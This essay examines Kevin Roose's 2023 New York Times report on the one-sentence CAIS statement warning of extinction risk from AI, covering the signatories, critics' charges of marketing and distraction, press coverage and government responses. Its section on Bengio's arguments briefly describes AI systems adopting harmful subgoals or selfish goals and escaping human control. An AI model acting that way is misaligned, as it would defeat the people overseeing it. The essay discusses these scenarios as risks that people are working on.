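# "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn": Kevin Roose's 2023 New York Times report

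## What was the warning that the Times reported?

On May 30, 2023, the New York Times published *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Kevin Roose's report on a one-sentence warning about artificial intelligence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, had released the warning that day as the Statement on AI Risk, with more than 350 signatories, including the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The signatories warned of extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. According to the organisers, many researchers had worried about this for years without saying so in public.

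### The sentence and its gaps

The signatories' entire statement was 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The German broadcaster DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the preamble was more than twice as long.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used the preamble on its *Statement on AI Risk* page to explain why it wanted signatures. It wrote that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it hoped to "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and everybody also knows that the others know it. A public list of names gives researchers who worry about extinction, but expect colleagues to laugh, less reason to keep quiet.

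The sentence commits a signatory only to the view that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing this risk belongs in the same class of priority as work on pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand over this century could sign it, and so could someone who thinks it is one in two within ten years. It also doesn't equate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe with that of a nuclear war, though some headlines were less careful. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) includes the phrase "on Scale with Nuclear War", and The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post story, has the same slant in its title.

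At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, seems to have read the sentence differently from its organisers. CAIS also announced the statement in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common subject. A commenter there reported that Schneier had published something like a retraction. The commenter wrote that Schneier had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not to the word "extinction".

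The sentence also doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone. According to DW, it omitted what the risks were, how severe the signatories thought they were, how to reduce them and who should do it. Elsewhere, CAIS divided the risks of AI into eight categories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), including AI-designed chemical weapons, personalised disinformation, complete human dependence on machines, and artificial minds that evolve beyond human control. Some of these could plausibly end in extinction, though disinformation could not on its own.

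Shortly before the release CAIS had also published a discussion of arguments by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind current AI systems) and one of the leading signatories. DW summarised four routes by which Bengio thought an AI could come to pursue goals that clash with human interests:

- A malicious person instructs it to do harm.
- Its designers specify its goal badly, and it acts on a mistaken reading.
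- It adopts subgoals of its own that serve the goal it was given, at too great a cost to people.
- Competition among AI systems favours the more selfish ones, much as natural selection does among animals.

Signatories did not have to accept any of these. One LessWrong commenter found that unsatisfactory and proposed asking each signatory to rate the probability of specific dangers. The public would have learned much more from such a survey than from the signatures, though it would probably also have exposed the disagreements that the single sentence avoided.

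### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months before the statement came out. Microsoft and Google launched chatbots early in 2023, and in March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their largest models for six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign and rejected a voluntary pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Meyer (2023) in the Fortune article *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

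Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, left Google that spring. The Los Angeles Times reported that he wanted to be free to speak about the possible harm from systems like those he had helped design. He had told the New York Times that he found it hard to see how to keep bad actors from misusing the technology. Meyer added that Hinton had held back from criticising any company while still working at Google, which is relevant to the pause letter.

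*Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'* (Sánchez, 2023), a summary of the Spanish edition of Roose's article published on a Mexican university's website, reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May to talk about regulation. On May 16, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee at a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". He told the senators that AI could cause significant harm to the world, giving disinformation and more precisely targeted drone strikes as examples. He also defended releasing the technology early, arguing that society could then learn to judge its risks before it became too powerful to control. In a blog post around the same time, he suggested an international body that could inspect AI systems and restrict their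 use, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Readers of the Times on May 30 had some reason to expect a warning from these people, since Altman had already asked Congress for rules and Hinton had left his job to speak out. The statement was new because the heads of competing companies and many of the field's best-known academics had endorsed the same words, and because those words included "extinction".

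### From an idea to 350 names

David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of a single-sentence statement because he thought it would draw wider agreement than another long letter. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement. He testified that for most of his career, researchers had treated human extinction from AI as taboo and feared for their jobs if they raised it. In 2023, he had told O'Brien that people used to mock him for his concerns. He thought scientists hesitated to speak out because they did not want to seem to be claiming that AI was conscious or magical. In his view, an AI system could threaten humanity without being self-aware or setting its own goals.

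Krueger also acknowledged that the sentence did not closely fit any one theory of the danger. He told O'Brien that he was not "wedded to some particular kind of risk", although he considered extinction caused by AI systems that escape human control to be historically the most controversial kind.

CAIS organised the statement under its executive director, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, who described its purpose much as Krueger did. He told O'Brien that the organisers had to get people "to sort of come out of the closet" because many were voicing their worries only to one another. He also told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming out" for some industry leaders, a remark that PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* repeated. The claim that many experts had kept quiet is plausible, and the length of the list is some evidence for it. But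 the claim rests mainly on the word of the people who gathered the signatures, and the list doesn't show how many signatories had been silent before. Bengio, for example, had signed the pause letter two months earlier.

Hendrycks explained to several reporters why the statement was so short. He told the Times, as quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), that the organisers had not wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", and added, "When that happens, it dilutes the message." He told Fortune that in a longer text "people might object to small details". O'Brien reported another reason, that the scientists CAIS hoped to unite might not agree on which risks were most likely or which remedies were best. Hendrycks wanted the public to acknowledge the stakes before arguing about policy.

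The pause letter shows why this mattered. Altman's published complaint about that letter concerned a detail, where a pause should apply. He signed the later statement, which did not call for a pause. Meyer also suspected that company heads signed because a sentence without concrete measures left them free to do as they liked. Both explanations fit the facts, and the signatures alone do not show which mattered more to Altman or the other signers.

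CAIS verified signatories by email or through personal contact, and the time this took annoyed some supporters. One commenter on LessWrong complained that the list had not been updated since at least the day before the announcement, so a person who signed at a friend's request could not find their own name on it. He said this was the second such effort to have trouble with the basic task of accepting and verifying signatures. Somebody helping the organisers replied that a team was working through the backlog and had added names since the launch. The missing names mattered because an academic worried about AI would gain more from learning which nearby colleagues had signed than from learning that Hinton had.

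### Who signed and who did not

Company leaders drew the most attention. Besides Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, they included Anthropic president Daniela Amodei, Microsoft chief technology officer Kevin Scott, Microsoft chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and senior Google executive James Manyika. The Spokesman-Review counted 38 signatories from Google DeepMind, roughly one in nine of the total.

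The list drew its scientific authority from academics. CAIS stressed that Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists in the world. It also pointed to signatories who had written standard textbooks: Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig on artificial intelligence, Ian Goodfellow (with Bengio) on deep learning, and Andrew Barto on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. More than 100 professors of AI had signed by the day of release, some at Chinese universities. Academia and industry overlapped, however. Goodfellow is listed as a scientist at Google DeepMind, and so is David Silver, a creator of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, who also holds a university post. Ilya Sutskever, whom CAIS credited with work on every version of GPT, was OpenAI's chief scientist.

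CAIS also recruited people who study the two dangers named in the sentence, along with climate scientists, philosophers and lawyers. The signatories included Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs; the Harvard constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe; Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia; and the singer Grimes. Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. The experts among them could speak to how governments handle large dangers, but their signatures add little to the technical case that AI is a large danger.

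Several prominent people did not sign. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and worked at Meta, was absent, as were all of Meta's leaders. CAIS drew attention to this in its press release, and The Decoder, an AI news site, gave it a subheading. Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft did not sign, although senior people under them did. Neither did Musk and Wozniak, the best-known names on the pause letter, though the list now includes two co-founders of Musk's AI company, xAI. One LessWrong commenter thought the most important missing name was Andrew Ng, whose courses had taught many people machine learning. A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, since a person may decline because of company policy or may never have been asked. Musk, for example, had already endorsed a more demanding text.

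### The article

Roose was a technology columnist at the Times and the author of *Futureproof*, an advice book on living with automation. His report appeared on the day of the release. Its headline attributed the warning to "industry leaders", whereas CAIS's press release had "Top AI Scientists". A Spanish edition followed on May 31. Judging by Sánchez's summary, Roose presented the statement alongside much of the background described above, including the White House meeting, Altman's proposals for regulation and the pause letter.

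The statement was among the biggest technology stories of that Tuesday, and the Associated Press, the Washington Post, Fortune, the Los Angeles Times and DW covered it within hours. Other outlets used the Times report as a source. The Daily Beast's *AI Industry Leaders Issue Stark Warning on ‘Risk of Extinction’* credited the Times for the figure of more than 350 signatories, and PopSci and the Columbia Journalism Review both quoted what Hendrycks had told the Times.

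According to the Center for AI Safety, the story also reached the front page. *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter reviewing the center's year, listed the outlets that had covered the statement and put "Front Page" in brackets after the New York Times. The entry doesn't give the date of the print edition or the headline the story carried there.

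## How did the article present those who signed and those who doubted?

The Center for AI Safety attributed its one-sentence statement to "Top AI Scientists" and listed Hinton and Bengio before any company executive, while the headline of Roose's article credited "Industry Leaders". Editors usually write the headlines at large newspapers, so the wording may not have been Roose's, but readers saw it before the article itself.

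### Scientists or industry leaders

A warning of extinction from top scientists will probably make readers ask whether it is true, while one from industry leaders is more likely to make them ask why those leaders keep building the technology, or what they stand to gain from the warning. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the statement "without precedent", according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’*. She asked when tech entrepreneurs had ever told the public that their work could wipe out the human race, and thought that competition kept them working on it anyway. PC Gamer joked about the same oddity in its headline, *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*.

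The article gave the professors less prominence than the industry leaders, although more professors signed. Brauner and Chan wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay TIME published in August 2023, that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Both were doctoral researchers who had helped draft the statement and collect signatures, so they had an interest in making that claim.

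Still, "industry leaders" was a defensible choice for a news story because the executives' signatures were the newest development. Hinton had already left Google to speak out, and Bengio had signed the pause letter, which no executive of a major AI company had backed.

Other newsrooms were divided over whether to call the signatories industry leaders or experts. DW called them "Top AI executives", the Washington Post "tech leaders" and The Daily Beast "AI Industry Leaders". NPR used "experts" in a story that the Los Angeles station LAist carried as *Leading Experts Warn Of A Risk Of Extinction From AI*. The Associated Press also used "experts" in its headline, *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023), but opened the story with "Scientists and tech industry leaders". Cheddar, a news network, carried a remark in which Hendrycks stressed that the signatories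 came "from all top universities".

A new headline could change a story's tone even when the reporting stayed the same. The Los Angeles Times credited the warning to "Prominent AI leaders". When GovTech, a magazine for public officials, reprinted the story, it used the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI? Tech Execs Issue Vague Warning".

### Doubt in the Times and in other outlets

All the remarks that other outlets repeated from Roose's article are by Hendrycks. According to Popular Science, he told the Times that many people, even in the AI community, wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in disaster. He said many people voiced such concerns in private. He also described the statement as a "coming out". These remarks presented the signatories as people who finally had the courage to speak publicly. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction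 Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, a short notice based on the article, presented them the same way.

That description fits some signatories much better than others. Altman had already made his concern public. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes him as saying at a 2015 conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".

As for doubters, IT Brew reported that the Times noted LeCun's absence from a list of signatories that included Hinton and Bengio. Published accounts of the article name no skeptic whom Roose quoted, but they are brief and focus on the warning, so he may have quoted one. Readers would have learned from LeCun's absence that a leading scientist stood apart, but not what he thought was wrong with the argument.

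Several outlets clearly presented critics' views on the same day. The Los Angeles Times cited the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who found CAIS's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. CAIS did not immediately answer the paper's question about its funders. The story's web address ends with the words "is it a marketing ploy", which do not appear in the headline.

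Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that AI does now, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The magazine also quoted the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who compared the signatories to a man shouting "hold me back!" before a fight he does not want, though he said in an email to the magazine that most of them mean well.

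In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies would release and keep improving a technology they feared so much. She quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who had tweeted that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use, bias and the damage their systems do to public information. Bender urged people to "make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask". A day later, Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted more critics, including the retired nuclear scientist Cheryl Rofer, who called the claim of extinction risk "BS".

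Goudarzi's question is awkward for the Bulletin, because veterans of the Manhattan Project founded it in 1945 to warn about the bomb they had helped to build. An interviewer for the Columbia Journalism Review raised this with John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, who answered that his writers held a variety of views and that the AI warnings would be useful if they moved governments to start managing the technology. The comparison with the Bulletin's founders suits Hinton better than Altman or Hassabis, who were still building AI.

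### Marketing and regulatory capture

The marketing objection rests on the inference that a product powerful enough to end civilisation must also be worth buying. Brian Merchant, a Los Angeles Times columnist, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. In a column that Salon quoted, he wrote that OpenAI had to persuade corporations that they would survive the coming upheaval only if they joined in.

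A different accusation is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves. A licensing system for powerful AI would cost a rich company little and might keep a newcomer out altogether. Altman had proposed licensing, and IT Brew reported objections that licensing bodies could give a few companies a de facto monopoly. Kantrowitz had in mind the precedent of Facebook and other social media companies, which had asked for regulation and then got a say when legislators wrote it.

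The best reply to both accusations is that the worry predates the companies. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his October 2026 essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of a 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei and others discussed how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. In February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

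Alexander also retells a New Yorker story about OpenAI in 2017. Page Hedley, an ethics adviser whom Amodei had hired, proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert a dangerous race. As Hedley remembered it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Brockman apparently did not see fear as a way to raise money.

People with no commercial stake in AI are worried too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. That outcome is broader than the one in the 2023 statement, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Alexander overstates his case by writing that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with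 a major AI company, since Hinton had worked at Google until spring 2023. But Hinton left that job so he could speak out, which makes a sales motive unlikely.

Leaders of most of the largest technology companies also played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. If predicting doom were good advertising, these men would probably have done it too. A critic could fairly answer that a young company looking for investors needs drama more than Microsoft does, but then the accusation covers only a few signatories.

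The evidence on capture is more mixed. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest models. Companies that wanted regulation as a barrier to newcomers might have welcomed it. But a company can ask for rules in general while fighting each particular rule, and the technology writer Robert Bateman accused Altman of roughly this in 2023. Bateman told his Twitter followers not to take the statement seriously, because weeks earlier Altman had talked of leaving the European market over proposed transparency requirements.

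Altman's record is the critics' strongest evidence. Six months after signing, he said in an interview that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. He may have changed his mind or adjusted his message to his company's needs, and his public statements are consistent with either explanation.

The marketing objection returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be honest and still sell the product, "intentional or not". He joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation,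 it can surely handle some work emails, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings.

This version is harder to refute because it accepts that the warnings are sincere, so nothing Amodei said in 2013 counts against it. But there is little evidence for its claim that talk of extinction brings in customers or investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, explains the boom more simply, arguing that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rush to build then made more people worry about extinction. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI impress investors. Yet if the warnings were advertising, they have not worked very well. AI stocks fell during the September warnings, as Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying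 Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, though she also criticises the executives. Capital Brief describes founders who seem baffled that the public has taken them at their word.

### Distraction from present harms

Beatrice Dias made the distraction objection against the Times article itself. In a caption beside the Times headline in her Flux essay, she criticized the paper for drawing attention to a hypothetical apocalypse and away from the way present-day AI entrenches oppression. She argued that the dystopia executives feared had already arrived for other people. Police departments, for example, use algorithms to find "hot spots" with high arrest rates and then send more officers there, although arrest rates partly reflect past bias in policing. Joy Buolamwini had also shown that facial recognition systems often failed on dark-skinned faces, which can lead to wrongful arrests.

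Émile Torres, a historian of human extinction, predicted on Twitter that the statement's signatories would never sign a similar one about harms that AI companies were already causing. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch wondered why company heads were more willing to gather to talk about extinction than about the damage their tools were doing. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* responded to the statement by listing problems that might be neglected, including mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. That June, Nature's editors urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" in the headline of an editorial, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

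On the day of the release, Hendrycks rejected the choice between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk. He listed systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use and cyberattacks as urgent risks alongside extinction and said that societies could manage several at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" Popular Science also reported his view that it would be reckless to address only present harms or to ignore them.

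Brauner and Chan went further, arguing that the two kinds of harm have common causes. One is that engineers can't reliably make AI systems do what they intend. They described an American health programme that was meant to direct care to the sickest patients and used past spending as a measure of need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the system discriminated against them. The second cause is pressure to deploy quickly with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority relied on risk profiles from an AI system and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty. Better auditing would help with such cases and perhaps with more dangerous systems later. But it would do little about most of Bender's list, such as taking data without permission and using a lot of electricity, which companies do on purpose with systems that work as intended.

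In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three experiments testing whether extinction headlines lower concern about present harms. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain during 2024 and gave some of them five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject.

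The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. Only the second experiment showed any sign of distraction, with participants rating the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In every group of that experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

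These results are evidence against the idea that readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias, but they are less informative about newspapers and governments. The control group saw no headlines, so nobody measured what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also leaves open how extinction talk affects funding, the choice of experts and regulators' attention. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

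Lennard, writing in The Intercept in September 2026, connected the complaint directly to the 2023 statement. Altman, Amodei and Musk had just called for slower AI development, and she found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Whatever the executives believed, she wrote, talk of existential risk was a "highly convenient" way to avoid harms already known. But her own evidence weakens the point, because the public resistance she describes grew during three years of prominent warnings about extinction, so those warnings can't have crowded it out entirely.

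### Reliance on industry sources

Dias also complained that news outlets turned mostly to industry leaders, computer scientists and government officials, and scarcely cited Timnit Gebru. Gebru had led research on large language models that predicted several of the problems executives now mention, including environmental harm, embedded discrimination and the inability to tell fact from fabrication. Google forced her out, and she later founded DAIR. Gebru objected to hearing about AI's dangers from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies".

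Research on the press gives this some support. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviewed it in *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (Nieman Lab, 2024). Nearly 60% of articles in British coverage from 2018 were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies from various countries found largely positive coverage.

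Other critics think the press is too gloomy. A Tow Center analysis found that hyped-up existential risks got disproportionate attention, according to IT Brew. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a study of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. The critics probably disagree partly because most of the studies Nielsen reviewed predate the surge of coverage after ChatGPT.

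Neither complaint fully fits Roose's article. Its headline attributed a frightening message to industry leaders, but Hendrycks, the source other outlets quote from it, ran a nonprofit. "Industry-led" therefore describes the headline better than what is known of the reporting. Hendrycks was hardly neutral, since he had organised the event he was describing. A news report published on the day of the release could not have covered a decade of research on algorithmic harm, but it could have included a sentence from DAIR, as Popular Science did.

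By September 2026, the complaint was about a different sort of insider. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) accused reporters of repeating the fears of young AI-company researchers who lacked the experience or credentials to judge them. Coxon, for example, was 27 and had spent four months at Anthropic. Bode accepted that people could use AI to make bioweapons or attack a power grid, but he saw no evidence that software was about to gain human awareness and kill everyone. Krueger's point that a system can be dangerous without being self-aware answers the objection about awareness. The complaint about credentials has little force against the statement Roose reported, because Hinton and Bengio signed it.

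## Did the article bring extinction risk into mainstream news?

Roose's article probably made little difference on its own. Large newspapers and magazines had been publishing warnings of human extinction for at least two months before it appeared, and most of the newsrooms that covered the Statement on AI Risk on May 30 could have done so without reading his article. The statement itself is more likely to have made a difference, since politicians responded to it, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of ChatGPT and other events that spring.

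### Coverage before May 30

In January 2023 the Daily Star, a British tabloid, told readers that humans "could go extinct" when evil superhuman robots rose up like the Terminator. By April the subject had reached more respected publications. That month, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt complained that "AI Doomerism is becoming mainstream thanks to mass media". She cited a New York Times essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, headlined "If we don't master A.I., it will master us". She also cited a TIME essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

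Weiss-Blatt thinks these fears are baseless and chose her examples to illustrate a panic, so they don't show how common such stories were. They do show that the idea had appeared in the Times before Roose reported the statement, but both pieces were opinion, which a newspaper can print without treating it as news. On May 30, reporters had an event to cover because hundreds of named people had endorsed the word "extinction."

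In February 2023, Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot produced messages urging him to end his marriage, and the Times put parts of the exchange on its front page. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) calls this story a turning point, after which "things escalated quickly". It gives no count of articles to support that, and it is arguing against "technopanic". But Kevin Scott of Microsoft, who later signed the statement, called Roose's story one of the most-read in the history of the Times. If he was right, Roose may have done more to make people afraid of AI with that story than with his May report.

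Editors also had a commercial reason to run such stories. Freethink reports that Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out, and that a Guardian writer's piece on worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as his piece on the best cases. Both claims come from the writers themselves, one of them in a tweet he later deleted. TIME's June 12, 2023 cover read "THE END OF HUMANITY". An essay from that issue went online on May 31, so the editors had probably planned the issue before they saw the statement.

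Many Americans were already worried. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. The center used the figure to show that the public agreed with the signatories, but it is also evidence that neither the statement nor a news report about it introduced people to the idea. In April, YouGov had asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

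### The spread on May 30

Techmeme, a website that ranks the day's technology news and groups reports on the same story, led with Roose's article and listed about 50 other outlets beneath it. This is good evidence that his article was prominent, but not that the other outlets relied on it. CAIS had published the one-sentence statement, the list of signatories and a press release online, with a contact address for reporters, and Hendrycks was giving interviews to several publications.

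Zahn (2023) covered the statement for ABC News that afternoon in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*. The Los Angeles Times also reported it directly and wrote that experts had come together "again", presenting the statement as a follow-up to the pause letter. A few other outlets, such as The Daily Beast, drew on the New York Times for details.

At the end of the year, the Center for AI Safety listed the BBC, Reuters, CNN, the Guardian, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal among the outlets that had covered the statement. These organisations have their own technology reporters and would very likely have run the story even if the Times had ignored it. Some editors may have given it more space because the Times put it on the front page, but nobody appears to have measured this.

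### Responses from governments

The British government was discussing existential risk before CAIS released the statement on May 30, 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Inquirer Technology's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023), a Reuters story, reported that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

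Sunak then responded publicly to the warning. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) quotes him as saying that people would be concerned by "the reports" of an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear war, and that he wanted to reassure them that the government was "looking very carefully at this". CAIS described this as a direct response to the statement, which is fair because his comparison with pandemics and nuclear war comes from it. But he was addressing people who had learned of the statement from the news, so the coverage as a whole also deserves some credit, though Roose's share is unclear.

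Two months before the CAIS statement, White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre laughed when Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked whether AI development meant that "literally everyone on Earth will die" (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*). Doocy was citing Yudkowsky, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. When a reporter asked her about the CAIS statement, Jean-Pierre replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that "we must first mitigate its risks".

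Her change of tone is probably the best evidence that the signatures mattered. Doocy had relied on one theorist's alarming prediction, while the later question was about Hinton, Bengio and three company heads the president had recently met. The evidence is still thin, because she may have been laughing at Doocy's wording, and the part of her later answer that CAIS quoted does not mention extinction.

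The third and most explicit response came from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who quoted the statement in full in her State of the Union address that September. Her speechwriters could have copied it from CAIS's website rather than from the Times article.

### The Overton window

In its review of 2023, CAIS claimed that its own statement had placed extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window of acceptable public discourse". Joseph Overton, a policy analyst at a libertarian think tank in Michigan, developed the idea of this window in the 1990s. He thought that politicians can safely hold only some of the possible positions on an issue at any given time, and that this range moves as people repeat ideas that once sounded fringe.

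CAIS had an obvious interest in the claim, since the statement was its best-known project and the same review ended with a request for donations. Its evidence was the three official responses and the list of news outlets. The timing also fits the claim poorly, because Weiss-Blatt was already complaining in April that the subject had become mainstream, and Sunak's meeting took place in May.

A narrower claim is more convincing, that the list of names protected researchers who feared ridicule and let an official quote the statement without having to defend Yudkowsky's proposals. The signatures would have had these effects whichever newspaper had reported them.

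The word "firmly" looks less justified in hindsight. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that the idea had mostly been outside the window of "career-safe political speech" and had rarely come up on the US Senate floor. He thought the window was more open in September 2026 than ever. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a professor could speak freely about extinction in 2023 while a senator still had little to gain from doing so.

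### Measurements of news, searches and opinion

The most detailed count of news coverage includes almost nothing published after Roose's article. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published between May 31, 2022 and May 31, 2023 on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. Together, the sites published an average of 132 such articles a month in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month in the six months after.

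They then used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share of labels that were warnings tripled. Two people also read 400 sentences about danger, half from each period. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. Very broad or unspecified threats, which presumably include most talk of extinction, roughly doubled to about 30%.

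Data collection ended a day after Roose's article appeared, so nearly all of this increase came before it. The data therefore support the view that coverage was already rising when he wrote, but they can't show what happened afterwards. The researchers left out the Times because it requires a subscription, and they don't claim to have shown that ChatGPT caused the increase.

Extinction may also have been a fairly small part of AI news even in 2023. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish media, found that the number of articles about AI jumped from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased most and those about long-term risks more modestly, but the majority of articles made no central argument about risk. Sweden is one small country, but its editors saw the same international warnings as editors elsewhere.

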